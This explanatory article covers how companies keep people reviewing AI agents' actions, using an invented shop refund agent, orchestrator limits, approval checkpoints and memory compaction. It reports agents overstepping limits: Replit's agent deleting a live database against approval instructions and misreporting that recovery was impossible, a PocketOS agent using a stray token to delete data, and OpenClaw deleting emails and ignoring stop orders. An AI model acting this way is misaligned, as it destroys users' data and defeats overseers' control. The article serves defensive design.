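# Human review of AI agent actions, and how narrow task agents come to work without it

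## What a narrow task agent does and where a person can review it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are outside functions that look something up or change something, such as reading an order, sending an email or paying out money. An agent can send money to the wrong account before anyone catches the mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake is wrong text that somebody may or may not act on. Companies therefore tend to begin with a person who approves the agent's actions, and many expect to need that person less over time. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants treated this kind of human control as the current default, and one from the energy industry described gradually releasing the human from that role as confidence builds.

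Dropping human review is easiest to defend for a narrow task agent, which does one defined job, such as handling a shop's refunds or renewing prescriptions.

### The agent cycle

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model can act on a shop's bank account only by outputting a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its inputs (for example, pay a refund, order 5512, $48). Ordinary software called the orchestrator, which engineers often call the harness, runs the call, stores the state of the case and enforces any limits the company has set. It then returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces its next call.

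Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a $48 kettle arrived cracked, and attaches a photo. A refund agent might handle it like this:

1. The orchestrator gives the model the customer's message, the shop's refund policy and a list of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a call to read the order. The orchestrator runs it and returns the record: one kettle, $48, delivered six days ago, no earlier refund.
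3. The model outputs a call to open the photo, and the orchestrator returns the image.
4. The model outputs a call to refund $48. The orchestrator makes the payment and returns a receipt.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer. The reply contains no tool call, so the run ends.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the same stopping rule: the loop continues until the model answers without calling a tool, or calls one the developer has marked as final. Some loops would never meet either condition. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) report in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that orchestrators in real use also cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the running time.

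The kettle example took three tool calls. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, mentions that the agent could make hundreds in a single turn, and nobody will read that many carefully.

A person can review the refund in step 4, between the model's output and the payment, while the refund is still only a line of text that the orchestrator has not run. If the orchestrator waits for a person's decision before running it, that pause is a checkpoint.

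### What makes a task narrow

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, distinguishes an agent's range of actions from its autonomy. The range of actions depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to reach its goal, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. Narrowing a task reduces the range of actions, while withdrawing review increases autonomy. A company can do either without the other, but the case for withdrawing review is much stronger if it has narrowed the task first.

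A refund agent is narrow if it has a short list of tools (read an order, open a photo, pay a refund, write to the customer), a defined set of cases (this shop's orders, except those involving legal threats or suspected fraud) and a spending limit. Anything outside those bounds goes to a person, which is called escalation.

A company can write "never refund more than $200" into the model's instructions, but the model may not always follow them. The company can instead have the orchestrator reject any larger payment, whatever the model outputs. IMDA recommends this second kind of limit wherever possible. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) bases a whole software design on such limits, with separate software enforcing a written specification of the permitted behaviour. In one of IMDA's case studies, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company,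 issues a credential before each monthly payroll run. The credential fixes which employee records the payroll agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

A general assistant with a web browser, by contrast, might be told to "handle my travel". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that this instruction leaves open how much the assistant may spend, which airports will do and whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket. Nobody can list in advance what such an assistant might do, so nobody can say how bad its worst mistake would be.

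A narrow task also needs a clear way to tell whether the work is correct. Zhu and Cai find that automatic checks are strongest where the facts are in structured records, such as database fields and payment receipts, and weakest for goals like treating a person fairly. They suggest that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests may be easier to verify than a stronger general model clicking through someone's account. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models as agents, notes that people can run software to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take real effort.

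Refunds fall somewhere in between. A few lines of code can confirm that the order exists, that the refund is no larger than the price and that the shop has not already paid it, but they can't confirm from the order record that a kettle arrived cracked. OpenAI advises companies to build agents for work where fixed rules fall short, and gives refund approval as an example. So the jobs that companies give to agents will usually have a part that code can check and a part that takes judgment, and the dispute over human review is mostly about the judgment.

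Narrowness also helps the case for autonomy by making an agent's record more informative. Refund requests resemble each other, so the agent's record on the last thousand is some guide to the next thousand. A general assistant that has booked forty flights correctly has shown very little about how it will handle a tax return. But a limit on each action does not limit the total. An agent that wrongly paid $200 a thousand times would lose $200,000 without breaking its spending rule, so a sensible orchestrator also has a daily cap.

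### Where a person can act

A person can review an agent's action before it takes effect (prior review) or afterwards (later review). There are several points across these two stages where a person can step in, and Zhu and Cai stress that the person sees different information at each one.

A person can approve a plan before the agent carries it out. For the kettle, the plan would be to read the order, look at the photo and pay the refund if the damage is visible. Reviewing the plan lets the person catch a wrong approach, but not a later mistake in the details, such as a refund of $84 on a $48 order. Plan approval suits long and varied work, but it adds little for a refund agent, whose plan barely changes from case to case.

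A person can approve a single action. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a model proposes cancelling an order, and the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call. The reviewer sees the exact order and amount. But an operator who has to look at every tool call may miss an important one, so it makes sense to require approval for the payment but not for the order lookup.

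To interrupt a run, a person has to be watching it. This suits a coding agent that runs for half an hour, and Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent move from approving each action towards monitoring and interrupting. A refund agent may finish before anyone has finished reading the customer's message.

A person can also review the finished result, which counts as prior review if it happens before anyone acts on that result. At Bank of Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, agents draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from, and staff must approve the draft before the bank relies on it. Reading the file after the kettle refund has gone out is later review, however soon it happens.

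Finally, a person can audit a sample. Reading 50 of yesterday's 1,000 cases, drawn at random, lets the shop estimate how often the agent goes wrong. It will not stop any of yesterday's bad refunds, and it will leave most of them undiscovered.

In all of these, the person or the company decides when review happens, whereas escalation is triggered by a risk signal. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that run on their own until such a signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence, and then halt and request human input.

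### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if people can fully undo its effects with little effort or expense. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong hour, for example, but it cannot unsend an email to the wrong customer. Reviewing a reversible action afterward can do most of what prior review does, without making anyone wait. If the action is irreversible, the company can only use later review to learn for next time. Zhu and Cai write that when an agent asks a person only after taking an irreversible step, the person has been notified but has no control.

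Being able to reverse an agent's actions is less useful if nobody checks its work. A wrong database entry may be easy to correct but still go unnoticed for two years.

In a sample of about a million tool calls by agents running on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. Its own model did the classifying, and close to half of the calls came from software engineering, where one task can involve a long string of file edits. The figure is a poor guide to an agent whose job is to pay people. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval, and a refund is a payment. The shop could write to the customer and ask for its $60 back, but the money would probably not be worth the effort and ill will. A mistaken refusal is easier to correct, because the shop can still pay if the customer complains and has not already gone elsewhere.

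### Three arrangements of oversight

These choices lead to three basic arrangements, usually called human in the loop, where a person approves each action; human on the loop, where a person monitors the agent and can step in; and human out of the loop, where the agent acts alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, which may be why people use the term so loosely.

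*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a clearer distinction, taken from the researchers Baum and Laux. A process with a person in the loop produces nothing without that person. A person on the loop stands outside a process that runs anyway, but can prevent, change or override its output. One way to tell which arrangement a company has is to check what happens to refunds while the reviewer is away. If they wait in a queue, the reviewer is in the loop. If they keep going out without the monitoring they usually get, the reviewer is on the loop. If nobody was monitoring them in the first place, the agent is acting alone.

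Monitoring takes less labour per case than approval, but it depends on the software to bring the right things to the person's attention. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) makes this point about people on the loop in agent testing, and it seems at least as true of live refunds. An agent that works "alone" is still subject to checks. In the loosest arrangement that IMDA describes, the agent needs no approval, but people may audit its actions afterwards. The orchestrator's limits and the escalation rules also stay in place.

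An agent need not have one arrangement for everything it does. Zhou and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting of the orchestrator, which a company can adjust for each task and each tool. (More formal scales of autonomy exist, with more levels.) Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, shows what this looks like in practice. According to IMDA, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted them:

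| Type of request | Share of requests | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests, status questions | 60% | The agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| Corrections to accounts and to links between systems | 30% | The agent diagnoses and proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
| Security changes, releases of live software | 10% | The agent does not touch them |

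### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer, whether a person or an automated checker, can let a bad action through or block a good one. An automated checker is a separate model or program that allows or blocks actions in a person's place. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful actions that the reviewer stops.

The catch rate means little on its own. A reviewer who rejects every refund has a perfect catch rate but angers customers who are owed refunds. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that a defence against attacks on agents may destroy the system's usefulness if it works by refusing many harmless actions, so tests should report both security and usefulness. The shop is also more likely to hear about a wrongly refused refund, because a customer denied $60 will often write again, while one who got $60 by mistake has no reason to.

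### The refund agent in figures

One example, a shop's refund agent, is enough to show how much money is at stake. The agent, the shop and its numbers are invented, and they stay the same throughout.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Refund requests | 1,000 a day |
| Largest refund the agent can pay | $200 |
| Average refund | $60 |
| Time for a person to review one request | 2 minutes |
| Cost of one review | $1 |
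| Average cost of a wrong refund | $60 |

Reviewing every request takes 2,000 minutes a day, or about 33 hours. That is full-time work for a little over four people and costs $1,000 a day.

Suppose the agent wrongly pays 5 requests in every 100. Without review, the shop loses 50 × $60 = $3,000 a day, so spending $1,000 a day on reviewers seems worthwhile. If the agent wrongly pays only 5 in every 1,000, the shop spends $1,000 a day to prevent a $300 loss. Review breaks even when the agent wrongly pays one request in 60, or about 1.7%.

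That threshold holds only if reviewers catch every wrong refund and never block a correct one. If they catch half of the wrong refunds, review pays for itself only when the agent gets at least one request in 30 wrong. Blocking correct refunds raises the threshold further.

The shop can easily calculate whether review is worth its cost once it knows how often its agent is wrong and how often its reviewers notice, but at first it knows neither. If reviewers reject one refund in 200, the agent may be very good, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. IMDA warns that a low rate of human overrides may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The shop therefore can't tell from the rejection rate alone when review is no longer worth its cost.

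## How software stops an agent for approval and resumes it

A reviewer's approval protects the shop only if the orchestrator holds the payment until the decision arrives, and then makes the approved payment once. A request may wait for hours while servers restart, customers phone in and colleagues change the order. Most failures happen during that wait or just after it.

### One refund from request to receipt

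Suppose a customer writes that a $140 coffee grinder stopped working after three days. The shop requires a person's approval for any refund over $100. (How to choose that figure is a separate problem.)

1. The model outputs a call to read the order, and the orchestrator returns the record: one grinder, $140, no earlier refund.
2. The model outputs a call to pay a refund, with exact arguments: order 7731, $140, to the original card.
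3. The orchestrator compares the call with its rules. The amount is below the hard limit of $200 but above $100, so the orchestrator holds the call.
4. The orchestrator writes the saved state to a database. This includes the conversation so far, the pending call and the facts behind it.
5. The orchestrator notifies a reviewer, who sees the proposed payment, the customer's message and the order.
6. The reviewer approves the payment, edits it or rejects it.
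7. If the answer is yes, the orchestrator reads the order again to check that nothing relevant has changed.
8. The orchestrator makes the payment, logs the receipt and the reviewer's name, and returns the receipt to the model, which writes to the customer.

Nothing has to keep running between steps 5 and 6. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the orchestrator resumes it by resending the saved conversation with the result added at the end.

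In outline, the orchestrator's code looks like this:

```
when the model proposes a call:
    if the call breaks a hard limit:   return a refusal with the reason
    if no approval rule matches:       run it, log it, return the result
    save request (exact call, run state, order facts,
                  new payment key, expiry time)
    notify reviewer and stop

when a decision arrives:
    if the request has expired or already has a decision:  ignore this one
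    log the decision
    if "reject":   resume the model with the reviewer's reason
    if "edit":     replace the call, then check the hard limits again
    lock the order
        if the order facts have changed:  start a new request and stop
        pay (saved call, payment key)
    unlock the order, log the receipt, resume the model with it

when a request expires with no decision:
    do not pay; pass the case to another person
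```

An edited amount has to pass the hard limits too, because a reviewer can type $1,400 by mistake. The model also needs the new amount. Otherwise the customer may get an email promising $140 after a payment of $120.

### What triggers a checkpoint

The $100 rule is a checkpoint the shop set in advance. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe two other kinds of review, those the agent requests and those the orchestrator starts.

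A rule fixed in the specification is predictable, and the agent can't decide whether it applies. But it covers only situations that somebody anticipated. If the customer mentions that the grinder gave her an electric shock, a rule about refund amounts won't stop the refund, though a person should certainly read her message. An agent with an "ask a person" tool might catch it, but only if it recognises that something is unusual, and it won't ask if it is confident in a wrong judgement.

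The orchestrator can check for patterns across cases, which the agent usually can't. Five refunds to the same address in a week may each be under $100 and look reasonable, so the orchestrator has to count them and send them to a person for review. A refund agent can use all three kinds of checkpoint, but the shop should protect its money with the ones that don't depend on the model's judgment.

### Paying twice

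Suppose the orchestrator sends the $140 payment and the connection drops before the receipt comes back. The payment may or may not have gone through. If the orchestrator tries again, the customer may receive $280.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the orchestrator attaches to the payment. If the payment service receives the same key twice, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. A retry in the next time window would therefore get a new key, and the customer would get a second payment. It is safer to create the key once, when the orchestrator saves the request, and reuse it for every attempt.

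Computing the key from the contents alone, without the time, has the opposite fault. A customer who bought two identical grinders, both broken, might get only one refund. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that such matching can suppress legitimate actions. It also advises against relying on keys that the model supplies. After a failure, the model may generate the step again with a different key.

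Keys can also expire. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default, so if a payment went out on Friday and the orchestrator retried it on Monday, the customer could be paid again. The shop can guard against this by checking its own payment records before any retry. That check is also the fallback for services that don't accept keys, though *Verified Tool Calls* notes that two retries running at the same time can still both pass it.

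Some payment services make the key optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout system that requires a key on its ordinary web interface but does not require one to complete a purchase through its interface for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

A second decision can also cause a second payment. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested this on version 1.2.9 of LangGraph, a software library for building agents. The first approval ran the tool once, with the value 10. The testers then resumed the same run with an edited decision, and the tool ran again, still with the value 10. With the same fault, a reviewer who approved $140 and then tried to correct it to $120 could send the customer $280. In another test, with a pause set just before the tool step, an extra resume did nothing. Because the outcome depends on how the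 developer builds the pause, the orchestrator should keep its own record of which requests already have a decision.

### Paying something the reviewer did not approve

An agent can run a payment only once and still make the wrong payment. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws the makers had since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for instance after someone rewrote an approved script.

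The remedy for the 12 is to bind the approval to the exact call. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, does this with a single-use permit that lists the operation and its exact arguments. The software rejects any call that differs from the permit. A call uses up its permit even if the tool fails, so a retry needs a new approval. This seems stricter than necessary for refunds, since the shop can safely retry the same payment under the same key.

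Approving a tool permits much more than approving a single call to it. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes an option that keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run. This is convenient for a coding agent that runs the same harmless test forty times. With a refund tool, a reviewer who approved a $140 refund would also have approved a later $190 refund that nobody had seen.

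A reviewer can approve the right call too late. If the request waits overnight and the customer phones in the morning, a colleague may already have refunded the grinder. The idempotency key would not prevent a second refund, because the colleague's payment would have a different key or none. LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, advises developers to reread outside facts such as prices and stock after a long pause.

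To test whether models could do this checking themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five of them tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule, then changed the facts partway through. When they weren't told of the change, all five mostly went ahead with unauthorised actions, even when they had a tool that would have revealed it. When told in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all such actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. In a separate test using LangChain's approval process, the facts changed after the model's last turn, so no model could have reacted. A code check at the moment of execution refused 28 unauthorised changes that went through in matching runs without it.

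The check must also tie the approval to the version of the order that the reviewer saw. Suppose Ana approves a refund on version 7 of an order. A colleague then changes the order, making it version 8. Ben approves the refund on version 8 and then withdraws his approval. A check that tested each condition separately would find an active approval (Ana's) and an approval for the current version (Ben's), and would release the money even though no active approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's design avoids this by requiring a single approval that meets every condition.

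The recheck and the payment should also happen as one step, with the order locked, or the colleague could issue a refund between the two. The extra work takes little time; Santos-Grueiro's checker added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. An expiry time on the approval helps guard against changes that nobody thought to check for.

### When the reviewer is silent or gives no reason

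By default, a LangGraph run waits indefinitely, so an unanswered request does no harm by itself, but the customer may never hear back. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to the hosting company's tools for building agents, includes an expense-claim example that sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. In its timeout example, an approval request expires after seven days.

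The orchestrator needs a safe default for when review times out. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that the software block the action, which engineers call failing closed. That is right for a refund too, as long as a person picks up the case. Blocking alone isn't enough for an agent that renews prescriptions, because an unanswered request could leave a patient without medicine. The default there also has to include finding someone else to decide.

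During a long wait for approval, the shop may update its software. A run paused on Tuesday might resume on Thursday with new instructions, a different model or a renamed tool. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state and resuming each run on the matching version of the code. It also warns in its guide that saved state can contain any data the application supplied to the run, so developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of it. The refund agent's saved state would include a customer's messages and order history, perhaps for days.

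A rejection without a reason can also cause problems. If the model receives only the word "rejected" for the $140 refund, it might propose the same refund again or, worse, split it into two refunds of $70, each below the approval threshold. The reviewer should therefore give a reason that the model can use, such as "the grinder is still under the maker's warranty, so send the customer the claim form". OpenAI's toolkit can return the reviewer's message to the model as the result of that call, and it sends a standard text if there is no message. The orchestrator should also limit repeat attempts and apply the $100 rule to the total for an order, so that splitting a payment doesn't avoid review.

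### How three current tools pause and resume

Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted standard for how a run should pause, what the reviewer should see and how the run should resume. LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Cloudflare Agents each handle this differently. Cloudflare has several methods, and the table covers its Code Mode, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools.

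| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Cloudflare Code Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer sets the pause | In the code of a step or a tool | On the tool, either always or when a condition holds | On the tool |
| After approval | The step runs again from its beginning | The run continues from the held call | The program runs again, with saved results in place of completed calls |
| After rejection | The developer's code decides | The model receives a message and continues | The run ends, and earlier actions stand |
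| How long it can wait | No limit by default | As long as the application keeps the saved state | Until an expiry time that the developer sets |

LangGraph's restart is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose one step gives the customer a $10 goodwill credit and then pauses for approval of the $140 refund. When the reviewer answers, the step starts again from the top and the customer gets a second $10. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate step, or to make them safe to repeat. If one step contains several pauses, LangGraph matches answers to questions only by their order, so if the code skips a question on the second pass, LangGraph could apply a "yes" meant for one action to another. Since version 1.2.12, developers can have LangGraph check that an answer has the right form, such as a number for an amount, but not that it fits the question.

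OpenAI's toolkit attaches the pause to the tool and returns the pending calls as a list, so the developer has less to set up. The reviewer can approve or reject some calls and leave others waiting. The guide doesn't describe a direct way to edit a call, so a reviewer who prefers a $120 refund would probably reject the $140 call with a message and wait for the model to propose the new amount. This is slower, but the corrected refund becomes a new call with its own approval.

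Code Mode has the most protection against a changed call. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the software numbers every tool call and saves its arguments and result. After approval, the program runs again from the start and stops with an error if any call uses a different tool or different arguments than it did the first time. A late approval can't restart a run that has already finished.

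The saved results, however, include the order as it was first read. By default, the program reuses yesterday's copy of the order after the reviewer approves, even if a colleague refunded the grinder this morning. Developers can mark a lookup to run again, but it is safer to have the payment tool recheck the order. For waits of months, Cloudflare offers a separate product, Workflows, which holds a task until someone approves it or the time runs out.

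### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

These mechanisms don't help if the rule requiring approval appears only in the model's instructions. A language model's output depends on all the text it receives, so although it will usually follow the rule, a strange error message or a pushy customer can lead it to act without approval. During a long run, the instruction may also drop out of the agent's memory altogether. The orchestrator's $200 limit avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

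In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building with it. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the live system. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it acknowledged breaking explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

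According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin's team had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze and the approval requirement were only text instructions. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and its agent had direct access to the live data because development and live use shared one database. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he recovered the data.

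Replit's main remedy was to change what the agent could reach. In a post reproduced by NDTV, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had begun automatically separating development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor uses a development database and the published app uses another. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubted that this would be a true code freeze.

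A checkpoint in code can also fail if the agent has another way to perform the action. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its recent backups in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, had written explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, as Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, reports. According to Raj, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also worked for deletions, and the hosting service asked for no confirmation. (The hosting company later restored the data. Crane's account of the agent's reasoning relies heavily on the agent's own explanation, which may not be accurate.)

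In the refund agent, the orchestrator should hold the credentials for the payment service, and the model should never have them. The model can then pay a refund only by proposing a call, which the orchestrator can pause for approval. Code Mode similarly lets the program that the model writes call a service without ever receiving its password.

Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype gives some idea of how often code-level limits come into play. In 25 runs of each of three sample applications, they showed every agent the full list of tools but gave it narrow permissions. The agents proposed 187 actions outside their permissions, and the software blocked them all. Luo and Leon-Garcia present these counts as a description of the prototype, and nobody was trying to break it, so the counts are weak evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker.

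Prompt instructions are still useful. An agent that constantly proposes forbidden refunds wastes time even if they all fail, and some rules, such as "be generous with customers who have had a bad week", are hard to express in code. A sensible division is to put amounts, permissions and approval rules in code and leave tone and judgment to the prompt.

### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the refund agent passes the customer's photos to a second agent that assesses damage. The second agent replies "damage confirmed", and the refund agent proposes the $140 payment. The reviewer sees a correct amount, a valid order and a statement that the damage is confirmed. If the second agent looked at the wrong photo, the reviewer can't tell, because the screen shows the proposed payment but not how the agents arrived at it.

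In OpenAI's toolkit, if a sub-agent proposes a call that needs approval, the request appears on the main run, so the reviewer doesn't have to search through nested runs to find it. The developer can also require approval before the main agent hands work to the sub-agent. But the shop still has to give the reviewer the evidence, by attaching the original photo and the damage agent's full answer to the approval request.

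Delegation can also leave gaps in the automatic checks. OpenAI warns that in a chain of agents, its checks on incoming text run only for the first agent and its checks on the final answer only for the last one. A sub-agent in the middle could pay a refund without passing through either, so OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that makes the payment. (Automated checkers that follow a whole chain of delegation are another option.)

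Limiting what a sub-agent can do also helps. Luo and Leon-Garcia argue that a sub-agent should receive only the tools and data its task requires, and that the application's specification should cap how many sub-agents an agent can start and how far they can delegate in turn. The damage assessor needs to open photos but not to make payments. If it can only open photos, its worst mistake is a wrong answer, which a reviewer who has the photo can still catch before the payment is made.

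## What the agent remembers, and how reviewers' corrections change it

When a reviewer rejects the $140 refund because the coffee grinder is still under warranty, that fixes only one case. The agent may still propose the same refund for the next broken grinder, depending on what happens to the correction. Unless the company retrains the model, the agent "remembers" only the text that the orchestrator stores and later sends back to it.

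### Four kinds of memory

| Memory | What it holds for the refund agent | Who should be able to write to it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working text | Instructions, the customer's messages and tool results for the current run | The orchestrator, the customer and the model | Until the run ends or the orchestrator shortens it |
| Saved state | A paused run and its pending payment | The orchestrator only | Until someone decides the request or it expires |
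| Stored facts | "The shop replaced this customer's grinder in May" | The shop's systems and staff | Months or years, depending on the shop's policy |
| Learned rules | "If the maker's warranty covers the item, send the claim form" | A named employee, after checking | Until the rule expires or someone withdraws it |

The customer can write to the working text, so the shop has to be careful about what moves from there into lasting memory. Suppose a customer claims that a shop employee promised her refunds without photos. The working text shows this as the customer's message, but if the model can save it as a fact, the next run will receive it as part of the shop's own records, with no sign that it came from the person who wanted the refund. The model should only propose new facts and rules, and the shop's staff or systems should decide whether to save them.

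### How an instruction can vanish from a long run

The amount of text a model can take in at once is called its context window. When a run gets close to that limit, the orchestrator usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. A single kettle refund should never need it, but an agent that handled a whole day's requests in one run might.

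The summaries tend to keep the goal and lose the restrictions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) checked which of 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. The summaries left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and drops prohibitions because it can continue without them.

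The losses also build up, since each summary draws on the one before. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first summary and nearly two after the tenth. But summarising earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so a company that checked only the finished work might not notice the losses.

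In February 2026 this seems to have happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, who was using an agent called OpenClaw to tidy her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages. It ignored several orders to stop, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. Ahmed (2026) reports in Fortune that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

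The diagnosis is Yue's own, and she was unsure of parts of it. She had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her wondering whether she had missed something. Accounts of the damage also differ. A conference speaker quoted by Ahmed said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

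An experiment based on the case makes her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on an open-weight model an inbox and a similar instruction. The agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction and 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost. Restating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, which is still far too many for an irreversible action.

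In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and often planted one instruction at the start of a very long text, so 81% is probably closer to what a shop with a strong current model would see.

Where the instruction appears also matters. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same company policies through different channels and then summarised the history. Violations did not increase when the policy was in the system message, the standing instructions that the orchestrator sends with every call and does not summarise. They rose by 50 percentage points when the policy came as a user's instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. One of Chen's tasks had a $100 spending limit, much like the shop's approval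 threshold, and summarising raised violations of that limit by 43 points across seven models.

The simplest protection for a refund agent is to start a new run for every case. If a run gets long, the orchestrator can keep the user's restrictions in a separate list and add them back after each summary. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a list like this preserved over 90% of restrictions. The approval rule for payments is already in code, so a summary can't remove it.

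### Three ways to learn from a correction

If the shop wants the agent to learn from the grinder case, the orchestrator can store the corrected case and retrieve it when a similar request arrives. The model then sees the new request beside an old one with the right answer, and nobody has to work out a general rule. But the model may copy the wrong feature of the old case, or repeat a mistake in it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output followed the old output, whether or not the old output was correct.

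Alternatively, an employee can write a rule, such as "when the maker's warranty covers the item, send the claim form and do not refund". Staff can read, edit or delete the rule, and it applies to kettles as well as grinders. But it can also apply too widely, as when the maker has gone out of business and the agent still sends the customer a useless claim form.

The company can also train the model further on corrected cases, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The lesson then takes up no space in the working text and can't be lost when that text is summarized, but nobody can read it or delete it separately. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists further drawbacks, including the risk that the model loses older abilities and the need to repeat safety evaluations after every update. For most narrow agents, written rules seem the best place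 to start, mainly because a person can check them.

A correction can also backfire during the same run. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models and found that leaving a failed call and its error message in the working text made all of them more likely to output the call again. They output that exact call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, and the error message did little to offset it. Larger models may do better, but after a rejection it may still be safer for the orchestrator to replace the rejected call with a sentence stating the reviewer's decision.

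### Whether agents stop repeating mistakes

Tablan and colleagues tested written rules on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, and the agent attempted each task four times. It had to find the bank's policies among about 700 documents, and it succeeded only if the bank's database ended up correct. In one condition, the agent kept nothing between attempts. In another, it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded and wrote itself a lesson. In the last, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, as it might from a reviewer.

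| Feedback after each attempt | Success rate, Mistral Large | Success rate, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Right or wrong only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Right or wrong, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

With corrections, Sonnet solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Corrections helped Mistral more than verdicts alone did, which is another reason for reviewers to explain their rejections.

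These were favourable conditions, however. The feedback was never wrong and the same tasks kept coming back, so the results apply more to recurring requests than to unfamiliar ones. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. Even in these conditions, the lessons did not always last. When Mistral solved a task in the corrections condition, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that repair their own mistakes. Of the mistakes they repaired once, 76.9% stayed repaired at a second encounter and 67.3% through a third. If a shop's agent handles one warranty case correctly after a correction, it may still repeat the mistake later.

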